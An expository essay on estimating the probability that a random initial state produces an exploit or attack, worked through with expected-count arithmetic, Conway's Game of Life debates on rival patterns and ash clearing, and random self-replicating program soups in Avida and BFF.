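# The chance that a random initial state leads to an attack, and how the agent's own program changes it

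## The question and the arithmetic it needs

A random initial state is a full configuration of a system, picked by chance alone before the system's rules begin to change it. The system may be a grid of cells, a computer memory, a noisy machine, or a hypothesis about the world picked blindly from a long list. Almost all such states lead to nothing notable, but a few may lead to an attack, which here means any course of events that makes an agent or its computer act against its intended function, whether or not anyone planned it. A stray bit that makes a controller open the wrong valve is therefore an attack, and so is a hostile program that forms from noise.

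The probability of an attack depends on the system's laws, the probability of each initial state, and the system's size and duration. The rule that assigns probabilities to initial states is called the measure, and the simplest measure treats every bit as a fair coin flip. A larger or longer-lived system has more opportunities for an attack to arise by chance. The laws, measure, size and duration together make up a world model, and a probability of attack is always a probability within one. The calculation also needs a precise definition of an attack, which for software is harder to give than it sounds. The security researcher Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, points out that a software flaw can't be defined without knowing what a flawless version of the program would have done.

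### Two opposed arguments

The first argument is that an attacker is too complex to arise by chance. To find an agent, work out its weak points and act on them, an attacker needs senses, memory and a way to choose actions, and the random initial state has to produce all of these in working order. Each additional bit that must be right halves the probability. Oscar Cunningham, in a comment on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* by Flint (2021), applied this reasoning to a grid world with simple rules. He argued that even 10^120 random cells would supply arbitrary patterns of only about 400 cells, almost certainly too few for anything clever. *Computation Hazards*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong about harms that might arise merely from vast amounts of computation, similarly argues that no eight-bit program could be such a hazard on a normal computer, and that if hazards are rare, even a very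 large computation is unlikely to produce one unguided.

The reply is that an attack requires only an exploit and can happen without an attacker. An exploit is a specific input or configuration that triggers a flaw in a specific target. It can be tiny because the target already contains what is needed to do the harm, as a valve controller contains everything required to open the valve at the wrong moment. A commenter on *Computation Hazards* took a similar position, judging an accidental mind inside a game-playing program a far smaller hazard than noise errors in the 8-bit chips that run industrial equipment. An exploit can be as small as one bit. Dullien describes a small password server that an attacker can break by flipping a single well-chosen bit of its memory.

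The two arguments do not contradict each other. An attacker can be extremely improbable while an exploit is quite likely, and in a small enough system both may be extremely improbable. To tell which case applies, we need to estimate both probabilities.

### The expected count

Take one fixed pattern of n bits and a state in which every bit is a fair coin flip. At any given place the pattern appears with probability 2^-n, since each of its n bits has to match. If there are N places where it could begin, the average number of copies is

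N × 2^-n

because averages add up, even when the events behind them depend on one another. This average is the expected count. It equals one when n is log2 N, the number of times one must double 1 to reach N. Cunningham used the same formula and called it very much a heuristic. As an average it is exact apart from edge effects (a row of B bits has B − n + 1 starting places, slightly fewer than B). The heuristic part is the step from "one copy on average" to "a copy will be there".

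In 10^12 random bits, about 125 gigabytes, a given 30-bit string appears about 930 times on average and a given 40-bit string 0.9 times, so the threshold for one expected appearance lies just under 40 bits. A given 100-bit string has an expected count of 8 × 10^-19. A store a million times larger would move the threshold only from about 40 bits to 60.

Woodcock and Falletta (2024), in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, did the same arithmetic for a chimpanzee that hits one of 30 keys at random every second for a working life of 10^9 seconds. The chimpanzee has about a 5% chance of typing the word "bananas", which is about 34 bits on such a keyboard. For the sentence "I chimp, therefore I am", which has 23 characters, or about 113 bits, the probability is about 10^-25. Even with 200,000 chimpanzees typing until the heat death of the universe, the probability of producing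 a children's book of 1,800 words is roughly 6 × 10^-15043. In a large enough world, however, even very unlikely patterns become likely. Flint observed that if a region of a billion cells can hold an intelligent entity, a random grid of 2^1,000,000,000 cells should contain one by chance.

### From one pattern to every dangerous pattern

An attack can usually start from more than one pattern, and a pattern that is present may still do nothing. Debris from the surroundings may destroy it, or the agent that happens to be there may not have the flaw in question. So the expected number of attacks is a sum: for every dangerous pattern, take its expected count and multiply by the chance that a copy survives its surroundings and takes effect on the agent present. If M dangerous patterns share the same length n and the same chance q of taking effect, the sum comes to

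N × M × 2^-n × q

The four inputs, each easy to get wrong, are the number of trials N, the size n of the smallest sufficient pattern, the number M of such patterns, and the chance q of taking effect.

N is the number of places and moments at which the pattern would matter, and it can be far smaller than the size of the state. For example, if a program reads one 64-bit field at start-up and ignores the rest of a 125-gigabyte memory, a 64-bit exploit has only one trial, so N is 1.

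The size n refers to what has to be there at the start. Where the laws let a small seed grow into a large machine, the seed's size is the one that counts, and the first argument loses much of its force if it measures the finished attacker instead. Protection from the surroundings can add to the bill. Cunningham suggested that a structure born in a random field would want a buffer around it, and the price of a buffer depends on how particular it has to be. A border of 1,000 bits that must all be zero costs 1,000 bits. If one in a thousand arrangements of the border would do, it costs only about ten. (One can enter that cost under n or under q, but must not enter it under both.)

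People tend to leave out M when they discuss complexity. Suppose the dangerous patterns are 100 bits long, there are 10^12 places, and q is one. For an expected count of one, about 1.3 × 10^18 different strings would have to be dangerous, which is only about one in 10^12 of all 100-bit strings. The expected count then depends on the share of all patterns that are dangerous, and a long pattern is improbable only if few of its variants also work.

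Some made-up figures show how the two arguments combine in the sum. Suppose there are 10^12 places and a single 40-bit exploit, which has a one in a thousand chance of taking effect. The exploit contributes about 9 × 10^-4 to the sum. Suppose also that an attacker needs 10,000 bits, has 2^5,000 workable versions and never fails. Attackers then contribute about 10^-1493. With these figures, the first argument is right that attackers are extremely rare, but it underestimates the chance of an attack by nearly 1,500 orders of magnitude. Showing that an attack almost never happens requires showing that every term of the sum is small, including the terms for short patterns that nobody has thought of.

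The factor 2^-n assumes that each bit is equally likely to be a zero or a one. If the probability of a one is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the expected count of a run of 100 ones in 10^12 bits rises from 8 × 10^-19 to about 6.5 × 10^-11, so a modest bias increases it by a factor of about 80 million. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives this sensitivity as the main reason to care about probabilities below one in a billion, which ordinary sampling is likely to miss, because they can rise a great deal when the distribution of inputs shifts. The formula describes blind chance, so it does not apply to deliberate search, whether by an agent that selects among plans by their results or by an attacker looking for the very rare conditions under which a protection fails. The entry *Employ Probabilistic Techniques* (2014), in the catalogue of attack methods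 kept by the non-profit MITRE, covers such attackers.

### Why the count is an upper bound

The probability that a pattern appears at least once is at most the expected number of copies, because the number of copies is at least one whenever the pattern appears and zero otherwise. So if the expected number is 10^-18, the probability is at most 10^-18, however the copies depend on each other. Summing the expected numbers over a list of dangerous patterns likewise gives an upper bound on the probability that any dangerous pattern appears, provided the list is complete.

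A large expected count guarantees much less, as five flips of a fair coin show. The pattern HH (two heads in a row) has four possible places and a probability of 1/4 at each, so its expected count is one. The pattern HT has the same expected count. Yet of the 32 possible outcomes, 26 contain HT and only 19 contain HH. Copies of HH can overlap, as in HHH, so they are concentrated in fewer outcomes.

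When copies are rare and occur nearly independently, the probability of at least one is about 1 − e^-E, where E is the expected count. Woodcock and Falletta derive this form for their typists. If the expected count is 0.001, the probability is also about 0.001. If the expected count is one, the probability is about 63%, and if it is 930, at least one copy is almost certain.

Estimating the chance of finding a string from its expected count requires a correction when copies of the string can overlap. Mathematicians who study random text call a maximal set of overlapping copies a clump. In the notation of *Probabilistic Arithmetic Automata and their Applications* (2010), the string ACACAC holds two copies of ACAC in one clump. As a rough approximation, according to *Constructions for Clumps Statistics* (Bassino and colleagues, 2008), the clumps of a rare word are spread independently, and the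 number of copies in a clump follows a geometric law, in which each copy has the same probability of being followed by another overlapping copy. The standard worked case is a run of identical outcomes, which *A new method for obtaining sharp compound Poisson approximation error estimates* (2010) treats in detail. With fair bits, a string of 30 ones has a one-in-two chance of continuing into another overlapping copy, so a clump holds two copies on average. The 930 expected copies in 10^12 bits therefore form about 465 clumps. For a string of 50 ones, the expected count is 9 × 10^-4, and the probability of finding any is about half that.

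Two is the worst case for a single pattern of fair bits, because no pattern overlaps itself more readily than an unbroken run. Clustering that comes from the probability measure has no such limit. Suppose a memory is blank except that, once in a million starts, a copying fault fills it with 10^9 copies of an exploit. The probability of an attack is at most one in a million, but the expected count is 1,000, which is useless as an upper bound because no probability exceeds 1. Dividing the square of the average count by the average of the squared count gives a lower bound on the chance that at least one copy appears, and in this example that bound is exactly one in a million.

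### Description length

"Complex" in the first argument can mean that a pattern takes many bits to lay out, or that it takes many bits to describe. The second quantity is called description length, the number of bits needed to specify something. For a program, this is its length in a fixed language. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* informally defines the theoretical version, Kolmogorov complexity, as the length of the shortest effective description of a string. Changing the programming language shifts it by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

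Some very long strings have very short descriptions. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the example of towers of twos, in which each two is the exponent of the one before. A tower of five twos equals 2^65,536, which in binary is a one followed by 65,536 zeros. Such strings are rare, as *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) shows by counting descriptions. There are fewer than 2^(n−c) descriptions shorter than n − c bits, and each describes at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^c of the n-bit strings have a description more than c bits shorter than themselves. For example, fewer than one in 1,024 have a description more than ten bits shorter.

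Under fair coins, a string's probability depends only on its length, not on how simply it can be described. A million ones in a row have probability 2^-1,000,000 at a given place, the same as any other string of a million bits. A simplicity prior, which gives a hypothesis of description length K a weight of about 2^-K, gives this string a much higher weight, because "print a one a million times" is a very short program. An attacker with a large body and a short description is therefore extremely improbable under fair coins but may be far more probable under a simplicity prior. The laws can have a similar effect even with fair coins. If they execute whatever program the random bits spell, a short program can build a long and regular structure, and n is the length of the program.

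### Relative risk

The agent's own program is part of the initial state, and it affects which patterns are dangerous. Relative risk measures how much it matters: the probability of the event with the agent's program in place, divided by its probability with a harmless program in its place. For example:

When the agent's program is in memory, 3 in a million random initial states lead to an attack, compared with 1 in a million when a harmless program of the same length is in its place. The relative risk is therefore 3.

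The ratio is often easier to estimate than either probability. When both probabilities are small and the two programs face the same random surroundings, N cancels, and so does any other factor they share. The ratio then depends only on how many patterns can harm each program, how long those patterns are and how often they take effect. Someone who is unsure of the size of the world by twenty orders of magnitude can still have a fair idea of the relative risk. But a probability can be tiny even when the relative risk is large. For example, a relative risk of 1,000 on a base probability of 10^-30 gives a probability of 10^-27.

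Choosing the harmless program takes as much care as choosing the measure. Dullien compares two versions of the password server that do the same job. One stores its entries in a flat array, and the other stores them in linked lists, where each entry holds the address of the next. A single bit flip can make the linked-list version exploitable, but no single flip does this to the flat-array version. If the harmless program is as robust as the flat-array version and the world model includes no disturbances other than single bit flips, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. One then has to report the two probabilities side by side.

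## A random field in Conway's Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each on or off, that all update at once in steps. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise switches off. A cell that is off switches on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. The rules are deterministic, so the initial state determines every later state. Hobbyists have built working computers from Life's cells, so the grid could in principle hold an agent.

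Life is useful for estimating the probability of an attack because its world model is short and exact. Its laws can be stated in three sentences, and the measure assigns each cell's initial state by a fair coin flip. Anyone with a computer can run a small random field and count the patterns that form.

### Flint's control question

In 2021 Flint asked whether a small pattern could control what a huge random grid turns into. His grid has 10^30 rows and 10^30 columns, or 10^60 cells. A designer chooses every cell in a 10^20 by 10^20 square in the top-left corner, which is one in every 10^20 cells of the grid. Coin flips set the rest, and the designer doesn't get to see them. The designer wants the whole grid to look as much as possible like a giant smiley face after 10^60 steps.

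Once the coin flips have set the rest of the grid, each design for the corner leads to exactly one final state. There are 2^(10^40) designs and 2^(10^60) states of the whole grid, so no design can produce nearly all of the final states. Flint therefore asks for a picture with a short description, and for the final state to resemble it rather than match it exactly.

His own candidate solution is an AI made of cells, with sensors, hypotheses about its surroundings and a way to act on them. He also proposes the "AI hypothesis", that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through recognisably AI-like perception, cognition and action. He counts a pattern as controlling a region only if it could arrange the region into an arbitrary simple shape, which rules out things like an exploding star that merely affect a vast region. If the hypothesis is true, any rival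 that forms in the random part of the grid and competes for the whole grid must be as complex as an AI; otherwise, a much simpler pattern could be a rival.

No design can succeed in all possible surroundings. Charlie Steiner pointed out in the comments that another part of the grid might contain an equally capable agent working towards a frowny face. The grid ends in one state, so at most one of the two agents can succeed. Richard Kennaway gave a neater proof. Suppose the random part happens to contain a copy of the designed corner, rotated by 180 degrees, in the opposite corner, and every other cell is off. Life's rules treat all directions alike, so a grid that starts with this symmetry always keeps it. A smiley face doesn't have this symmetry, so it can never appear.

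Such surroundings almost never arise by chance. Kennaway's example requires every random cell to be in a particular state, which has a probability of about 2^-(10^60). Flint therefore changed the question to require success in only a share of the possible surroundings. He set the share at 99% in the body of his post, and at 1% in its appendix and in his reply to Steiner. Two opposed designs can't both succeed on a grid that contains both, but each can meet the 1% standard because the random surroundings of one hardly ever contain the other.

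The choice between 1% and 99% matters little if rivals are very rare, but it matters a lot if the main danger is ordinary debris, because a machine that survives in half of its possible surroundings passes the 1% test and fails the 99% test.

### How large a rival chance can assemble

Cunningham's argument that no rival AI should form depends on the expected count in a field of 10^120 cells. Since log2 of 10^120 is about 398.6, a given pattern of up to 398 cells should appear at least once on average. This includes nearly any pattern that fits in a 20-by-20 box. A given pattern that takes up all 400 cells of the box has an expected count of 0.39.

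The arithmetic is right for a field of that size, but Flint's grid has only 10^60 cells in all, and Cunningham squared that number. Using the correct number lowers the threshold to 199 cells, or a box of about 14 by 14. The error doesn't weaken his conclusion, because a smaller field is even less likely to contain a rival.

The table below gives expected counts for both sizes. The first row is for a glider surrounded by an empty margin one cell wide. A glider is a group of five on cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The fourth row is for the first known glider gun, which Bill Gosper found in 1970. A glider gun is a pattern that emits gliders forever.

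| Pattern, in one fixed orientation | Cells that must match | Expected count in 10^60 cells | Expected count in 10^120 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider with margin | 25 | 3 × 10^52 | 3 × 10^112 |
| Any given 40-cell pattern | 40 | 9 × 10^47 | 9 × 10^107 |
| Any given 14 by 14 box | 196 | 10 | 10^61 |
| Gosper's glider gun, 36 by 9 | 324 | 3 × 10^-38 | 3 × 10^22 |
| Any given 20 by 20 box | 400 | 4 × 10^-61 | 0.39 |
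| Any given billion-cell pattern | 10^9 | about 10^-301,000,000 | about 10^-301,000,000 |

The 2^(10^9) cells that a billion-cell entity would need make a number with some 301 million digits.

Even that many cells may be too few, because Cunningham wanted such an entity to have a protective border a million cells thick, with blocks at a density of 0.1%. A block is a two-by-two square of on cells, which stays as it is until something hits it. If fair coins set the cells, this border is far less likely to appear than the entity inside it. A billion cells form a square about 31,600 cells wide, and the border adds about 4.1 × 10^12 cells, nearly all of which have to be off. The field would then need roughly 2^(4 × 10^12) cells. The blocks may lie anywhere, but this lowers the exponent by only about 1%. A smaller field could be enough, since some borders that start with more on cells would die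 down to something just as harmless before they did any damage.

The argument has a gap, though. The threshold of 199 cells applies to one given pattern, and a great many larger patterns might serve as rivals. If a fraction f of all arrangements of some larger size would grow into rivals, the field contains about 10^60 × f of them on average, whatever that size is. To keep the expected number of rivals below 0.01, f has to be below 10^-62. That may well be true, because almost any random region of Life collapses into small debris. But it depends on what happens to large random regions under Life's laws, so counting the cells in a box can't establish it.

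### From coin flips to ash

The coin-flip measure describes only the initial state. Hobbyists call a random start a soup and the debris left once it settles ash. Ash consists mostly of small objects that either stay still or repeat a short cycle. *Soup*, an entry in the hobbyists' encyclopedia LifeWiki, gives the density of ash as about 0.0287, or one "on" cell in 35, when between a quarter and a half of the cells start on. *Ash* (Shintyakov, 2008) gives almost the same figure, 0.027982, and reports that the starting density hardly affects it.

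Cunningham's count applies to the initial state, so it doesn't support his claim that the ash should contain any pattern that fits in a 20 by 20 box. A 20 by 20 patch of the random initial state has 200 live cells on average, while a patch of ash that size has 11 or 12. Most patterns are unstable, so they can't persist in settled ash. Some, called Gardens of Eden, can't occur at any time after the start because no earlier state leads to them.

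The laws produce other patterns in quantity, making them far more common than coin flips would. LifeWiki's *The Online Life-Like CA Soup Search* describes a census that Nathaniel Johnston ran with volunteers between 2009 and 2011. They ran at least 6,412,048,029 soups of 20 by 20 cells on an otherwise empty plane and counted at least 174,631,866,050 objects, about 27 per soup. According to LifeWiki's *Common*, the block, the blinker (a row of three cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical) and the beehive (a ring of six cells) turn up in nearly every soup. Large searches now report to a site called Catagolue. Its search program, *apgsearch*, runs about 7,200 soups a second on one core of an ordinary desktop processor.

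An estimate of a pattern's chance of appearing can be far too low if it is based on the pattern's finished size. Tim Coe discovered a moving pattern called the Coe ship in 1995, and Life Lexicon's *Coe ship* records that one appeared in a random soup on Catagolue in December 2015. The ship fills a box of 10 by 9 cells. Life Lexicon's *soup* gives 16 by 16 as a typical size for the soups in these searches. A soup of that size has a probability of about 4 × 10^-25 of containing the ship's published form at the start, counting all eight orientations. At 7,200 soups a second, one core would need about 10^13 years to find one. The ship therefore almost certainly wasn't in the initial state, but formed later from a starting arrangement that was much more likely to occur by chance.

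Rivals might form from small seeds in the same way, and the census is only weak evidence against this. If none of its 6.4 billion soups grew into a rival, we can rule out a share of rival-producing soups above roughly one in two billion, for soups of that size on an empty plane. For the argument to hold, the share must be more than fifty orders of magnitude smaller than that. LifeWiki leaves the question open for infinite fields, where a rare self-copying pattern might build a colony large enough to survive its collisions with the ash.

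The outcome also depends on the initial density of live cells. LifeWiki reports that when only a tiny fraction of cells start on, blocks and blinkers dominate at first, with about two blocks for every blinker. Simple patterns that grow without limit take over much later, and nobody knows what eventually happens to such a field. *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life* recounts Schroeppel's conjecture that chains of glider collisions would eventually produce a pattern that copies itself.

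A thin start also makes patterns with few live cells more likely. If one cell in a thousand is on, a given stretch of a million cells is empty with probability about 2^-1,440, compared with 2^-1,000,000 under fair coins. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* describes how 15 gliders, with only 75 live cells between them, can assemble very large patterns. This doesn't make large machines likely, because the instructions for the construction lie in the distances between the gliders, and a distance of at most D cells can hold only about log2 D bits. To encode 10,000 bits, some of the distances would have to exceed 2^300 cells, while Flint's grid is only about 2^100 cells wide. The gliders would also need a clear path the whole way.

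### Gliders, guns and eaters

Even if no rival exists, the random field contains many patterns that can make a machine fail. Flint notes that a computer built in Life stops working if almost any of its on cells switches off, and that one stray cell can quickly change how a pattern develops. An exploit against an unshielded machine can therefore be as small as a glider. The initial state of his grid should contain about 3 × 10^52 gliders of each form, each with a clear margin around it, and more appear as the field settles. Most of them quickly hit something else, but one will soon reach a machine at the edge of a random field.

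It will also get no warning through empty space. The commenter chasmani objected that an AI in Life could not sense a glider and build a defence before it arrived, because no signal would travel faster than the glider. Cunningham confirmed that nothing crosses empty space faster than a glider. Flint accepted the point but compared gliders to photons, which travel much faster than signals in a brain. Animals cope with photons because their bodies are so much larger that a single photon has little effect. On this view, a machine in Life would have to be enormous compared with a glider and built from parts that can survive a collision with one. Whether Life allows such parts is an open question.

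A glider gun in the ash is another hazard. Another commenter, Measure, thought that a large enough ash field would contain guns, which would restart the chaos. Cunningham replied that the chaos caused by their own gliders would destroy most guns. A gun that survived would keep clearing its line of fire until the stream hit an eater, a small stable object that absorbs a glider and then recovers its shape. The gun and the eater are then harmless to everything around them, but if a machine clearing the area removes the eater, the gliders will stream towards the machine.

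This hazard depends on the agent's own program. An agent can sit next to a gun and an eater indefinitely if its program leaves the ash alone, but clearing the ash turns the same pair into an attack. For this one kind of event, the relative risk of the clearing program is therefore very high, however rare guns are. Guns are probably rare on Flint's grid. The table gives 3 × 10^-38 for Gosper's gun in the initial state, so any gun on the grid would almost certainly have to form while the field settles.

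### Clearing the ash

A machine must turn ash into empty space before it can draw a picture across the grid. In a January 2009 reply to Shintyakov, Dave Greene, an experienced builder of Life patterns, said he thought a reliable cleaner was very unlikely to exist, but he sketched one. From behind a screen of blocks, the machine would test nearby space one cell at a time, using some reaction that destroyed most common objects. A signal would come back if the tested cell was empty. If none came, the machine would treat this as a sign that it had made new debris and start again from the first cell.

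Trials with simple streams of gliders have given mixed results. In the forum thread *Life inside the game of life*, a hobbyist called itaibn fired gliders into random ash along a single line. With one glider every 200 or every 1,000 steps, the stream usually cut a path, in some runs 10,000 cells long. With one every 30 or 100 steps, it seemed to fail. The trials were informal, their results varied a lot at random, and itaibn applied no statistical tests. Attempts to widen the path failed. Sometimes the gliders built crystals, which are regular structures that grow back towards the source, although other debris often broke these up. Eaters were harder to get past. Itaibn had calculated from an older census that a path could run for 2.6 million cells before an eater blocked it, but the experiments showed that this was far too high.

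A single gun would also be too slow. With one glider fired every 200 steps, the path grew by one cell about every 20 gliders, or 4,000 steps. Flint's deadline allows one step per cell of the grid, so a gun that cut paths five cells wide would take about 800 times too long. A great many guns would have to work side by side, and the controlled corner has plenty of room for them.

Cunningham tried a wider front in 2021. He slowly fired gliders along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would destroy more ash than it made. Instead, the collisions added ash overall, and a "stalagmite of ash" grew back towards the source. A reader of Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter thought this kind of trouble made the problem insoluble. In Life the only way to examine a region is to send something into it, and if the region contains ash, the probe disturbs it and usually makes it grow. One reason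 for optimism is that Life's rules are not reversible, so disorder can in principle vanish.

In the thread that itaibn started, Greene pointed out that a cleaner needn't be foolproof if it belongs to a machine that copies itself. As long as fewer than half the attempts fail, the number of copies grows. Making a smiley face that covers the whole grid requires a much more reliable cleaner. Flint's grid contains about 10^54 patches of a million cells each, so even if only one patch in a billion held something the cleaner could never recover from, it would meet about 10^45 such patches. To succeed in 99% of random surroundings, it would have to recover from practically everything in the ash.

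Some of that debris could mislead the cleaner. Greene warned in *Life inside the game of life* that one could design a group of objects that sends back a false all-clear signal when the test reaction goes off beside it. The machine would then start to build a copy of itself in a space still full of debris, with disastrous results. Such a group is an exploit in the full sense, because it is inert by itself and dangerous only to a machine that relies on that signal. If such a group fits in a box of 12 by 12 cells with its margin, the initial state should contain about 4 × 10^16 copies by chance, though the surrounding chaos would destroy most of them before the cleaner arrived.

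Greene later became more hopeful. He commented under Flint's post about experiments from October 2021 that the technology for clearing ash wasn't "entirely proven yet" but looked much more likely to work than it had a year earlier. He thought a cleaner might be reliable enough for a very slow smiley-face constructor to succeed more than 99% of the time. Work was still going on in the summer of 2026, when a post in the forum thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas* mentioned a hobbyist, PK22, who was looking for groups of spaceships (patterns that travel across the grid) that could clear ash when fired together. PK22 found a reaction in which a single block absorbs two of the ships. Blocks are among the most common objects in ash, so this reaction hinders a cleaner more than it helps.

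### Does a rival have to be intelligent?

Itaibn also questioned Flint's AI hypothesis, commenting on his post as itaibn0. The objection rests on a distinction between inner and outer intelligence. Inner intelligence is what an object has as an agent, and it appears in how the object responds to new situations. Outer intelligence is what it takes to create the object, and it appears in the ingenuity of the design. A mechanical watch has practically no inner intelligence, but inventing it took a good deal of outer intelligence.

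itaibn0 thought that controlling a random Life grid may take a lot of outer intelligence but very little inner intelligence. Ash looks much the same everywhere, so a method that clears one region should clear them all, and a designer can work it out in advance and build it into the pattern as a fixed routine. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, outlined a routine that would use walls to keep out the chaos, wait a long time for the field to settle, and then send ships to identify and dismantle what remained. Gurkenglas compared its intelligence to that of an ordinary computer game. Cunningham replied that a ship used as a sensor creates more chaos whenever it hits something unexpected.

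Flint replied that matter in our own universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet a small device that could rearrange the cosmos would seem to need something like an AI. itaibn0 answered that the universe is even only at the largest scales. At smaller scales it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is valuable because it can deal with that variety. A random Life field has almost no structure at scales between its small debris and the uniform field as a whole. Richard Ngo pointed to trees and bacteria, which started small and reshaped the Earth without any intelligent controller. Flint was willing to put them in the same category as future AIs, but Ngo objected that this was far from the normal meaning of "AI". If trees and bacteria count, the hypothesis is easier to defend, but it no longer implies that a rival must be able to think.

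itaibn0's distinction weakens the argument that an attacker is too complex to arise by chance, because a rival that takes over the grid by a fixed routine could work with very little sensing or memory. It would probably still be large. In his reply to Shintyakov, Greene estimated that a self-copying machine with an ash cleaner attached would be much larger than one that works only in empty space. Such a machine is unlikely to arise directly from 10^60 coin flips, but it remains an open question how small a seed could grow into one.

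Both conclusions depend on filling the rest of the grid with fair coin flips. In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy suggested a simplicity prior as an alternative, which would make large rivals with short descriptions far more likely. The surroundings would also contain regularities that the designer couldn't know in advance, so a fixed routine might no longer be enough.

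## Random soups of short programs

Nobody knows how small a seed could grow into a self-copying machine in Life, but the question is easier to study in populations of short random programs. Researchers interested in the origin of life have tested every program of a given length, and have run whole populations thousands of times, to count the replicators, which are programs that make working copies of themselves.

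### Every short program in Avida

Avida is a simulator that gives each program its own virtual processor. A program with the right instructions can reserve memory for a child, copy itself into that memory and split the child off. The language has 26 instructions, so there are 26^8, or about 209 billion, programs of eight instructions. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) tested all of them and found 914 replicators, about one in 228 million. It also tested all 8 billion programs of seven instructions and found none.

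Two related studies tested programs of other lengths. *From Entropy to Information* (Adami and LaBar, 2015) covers every program of five or six instructions and random samples of longer ones. *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world* (C G and Adami, 2021) covers every program of nine instructions. A program counted as a replicator only if its offspring could also replicate. Many random programs divided once but left two offspring that could not.

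| Instructions | Programs tested | Replicators found | Share that replicate | Chance of one fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all 11,881,376 | 0 | 0 | 8 × 10^-8 |
| 6 | all 308,915,776 | 0 | 0 | 3 × 10^-9 |
| 7 | all 8.0 × 10^9 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 10^-10 |
| 8 | all 2.09 × 10^11 | 914 | 4.4 × 10^-9 | 4.8 × 10^-12 |
| 9 | all 5.43 × 10^12 | 36,171 | 6.7 × 10^-9 | 1.8 × 10^-13 |
| 15 | sample of 10^9 | 58 | 5.8 × 10^-8 | 6 × 10^-22 |
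| 30 | sample of 10^9 | 106 | 1.1 × 10^-7 | 4 × 10^-43 |
| 100 | sample of 3 × 10^8 | 17 | 5.7 × 10^-8 | 3 × 10^-142 |

The last column gives the naive estimate, which is the probability 2^-n of drawing one particular program of n bits. Each instruction is one of 26 and carries about 4.7 bits, so a program of eight instructions has 37.6 bits and a probability of 4.8 × 10^-12. The true probability of drawing a replicator is 914 times higher, because M, the number of eight-instruction programs that replicate, is 914. This is the same as the probability of drawing one fixed pattern of 27.8 bits.

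Avida's users had a hand-written replicator of 15 instructions. If it were the only one of that length, a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it. Adami and LaBar found 58 others in a sample of a billion programs. Assuming that only one replicator exists therefore underestimates their frequency by a factor of about 10^14 at length 15, and by more than 10^134 at length 100.

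Longer programs replicate far more often than the naive estimate predicts because most of their instructions are filler. Adami and LaBar illustrate this with an imaginary string of letters that replicates if the word "origins" appears anywhere in it. A random string of 1,000 letters contains the word with probability about 1.2 × 10^-7, whereas the naive estimate for one fixed string of that length is 26^-1,000. The probability is much higher because only seven letters have to be right. Extra length helps only up to a point. The share of replicators falls between lengths 30 and 100, perhaps because some instructions ruin replication wherever they occur and a long program is more likely to contain one.

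The chance of finding a replicator also depends heavily on the probability distribution that programs are drawn from. Adami and LaBar counted how often each instruction occurred in their 58 replicators, then drew a billion new programs with those frequencies. They found 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many. Their formula, which ignores the order of instructions, had predicted an increase of about 81 times. They took the frequencies from known replicators, so the experiment doesn't show that a natural source of random programs would have such a bias. A bias can also make replicators rarer. Every replicator of length eight contains the three instructions that reserve memory, copy and divide, so a source that never produces one of them will never produce a replicator of that length.

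### Strings that overwrite each other

Avida's language has instructions made for reproduction. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started from something cruder. Their main language, BFF, extends a deliberately minimal programming language called Brainfuck. It has ten instructions, which move two heads along a tape, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and open or close a loop. The other 246 byte values do nothing when the program reaches them. An experiment runs as follows:

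1. The simulator fills about 131,000 tapes with 64 random bytes each. This population is the soup.
2. In each round, or epoch, it puts the tapes into random pairs and joins each pair into one tape of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the joined tape as a program, starting at the first byte, until the program ends or has read 8,192 characters. Code and data share the tape, so the program can overwrite any part of either half, including itself.
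4. It cuts the tape in two and returns both halves to the soup in their new state. It also changes a few bytes at random, at a default rate of 0.024%.

The procedure doesn't reward copying, but if the left half of a pair happens to copy itself over the right half, the soup then holds two copies, and each can copy itself again in the next epoch. A replicator that survives this early stage typically fills at least half of a soup of n tapes in about log n epochs. When tapes on a square grid could interact only with their neighbours, this time grew with the length of the grid's side instead.

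The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the soup, since near-identical tapes compress very well and random bytes barely compress. In 1,000 runs with the default settings, replicators took over in 40% of the soups within 16,000 epochs, and in a few almost immediately. In one run, the researchers traced every byte back to its origin. The first replicator appeared at epoch 2,355, but it couldn't handle zeros, which spread through the soup before a new family of replicators took over.

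### Lucky strings, mutation and interaction

The first replicator in a soup might be present in the initial state by chance, or it might arise later through mutation or through tapes rewriting one another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran several controls to distinguish these origins. In 1,000 runs that stopped after 128 epochs, long enough for a replicator present at the start to spread, only three soups changed. When they planted one hand-written replicator in a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. Otherwise, it was presumably destroyed or spread too slowly. A lone replicator is vulnerable because half the time it is on the right, where the code on the left can destroy it.

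If random replicators do about as well as the planted one, these two results suggest that at most about 1.4% of soups contain a replicator at the start. The true share could be far lower, because a steady rate that produces takeovers in 40% of runs over 16,000 epochs would produce about four in 1,000 runs of 128 epochs. The three observed takeovers are no more than one would expect if lucky initial strings played no part.

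Mutation was not necessary either. With the mutation rate set to zero, takeovers were roughly as common as before. When the sequence of pairings was also fixed, so that no new randomness entered after the start, about half the soups changed. The researchers concluded that most replicators come from tapes modifying themselves and each other.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the 2024 paper, has since qualified this conclusion. It introduces a test that detects a single replicator before it takes over. The test runs a program next to random noise, then runs the resulting copy next to new noise, and so on for five generations. It repeats this along several independent lines and checks how many of the 64 bytes survive in the same positions. With this test, the team could compare the interacting soup with programs drawn at random.

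| Where new programs come from | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| The interacting soup | 5 million |
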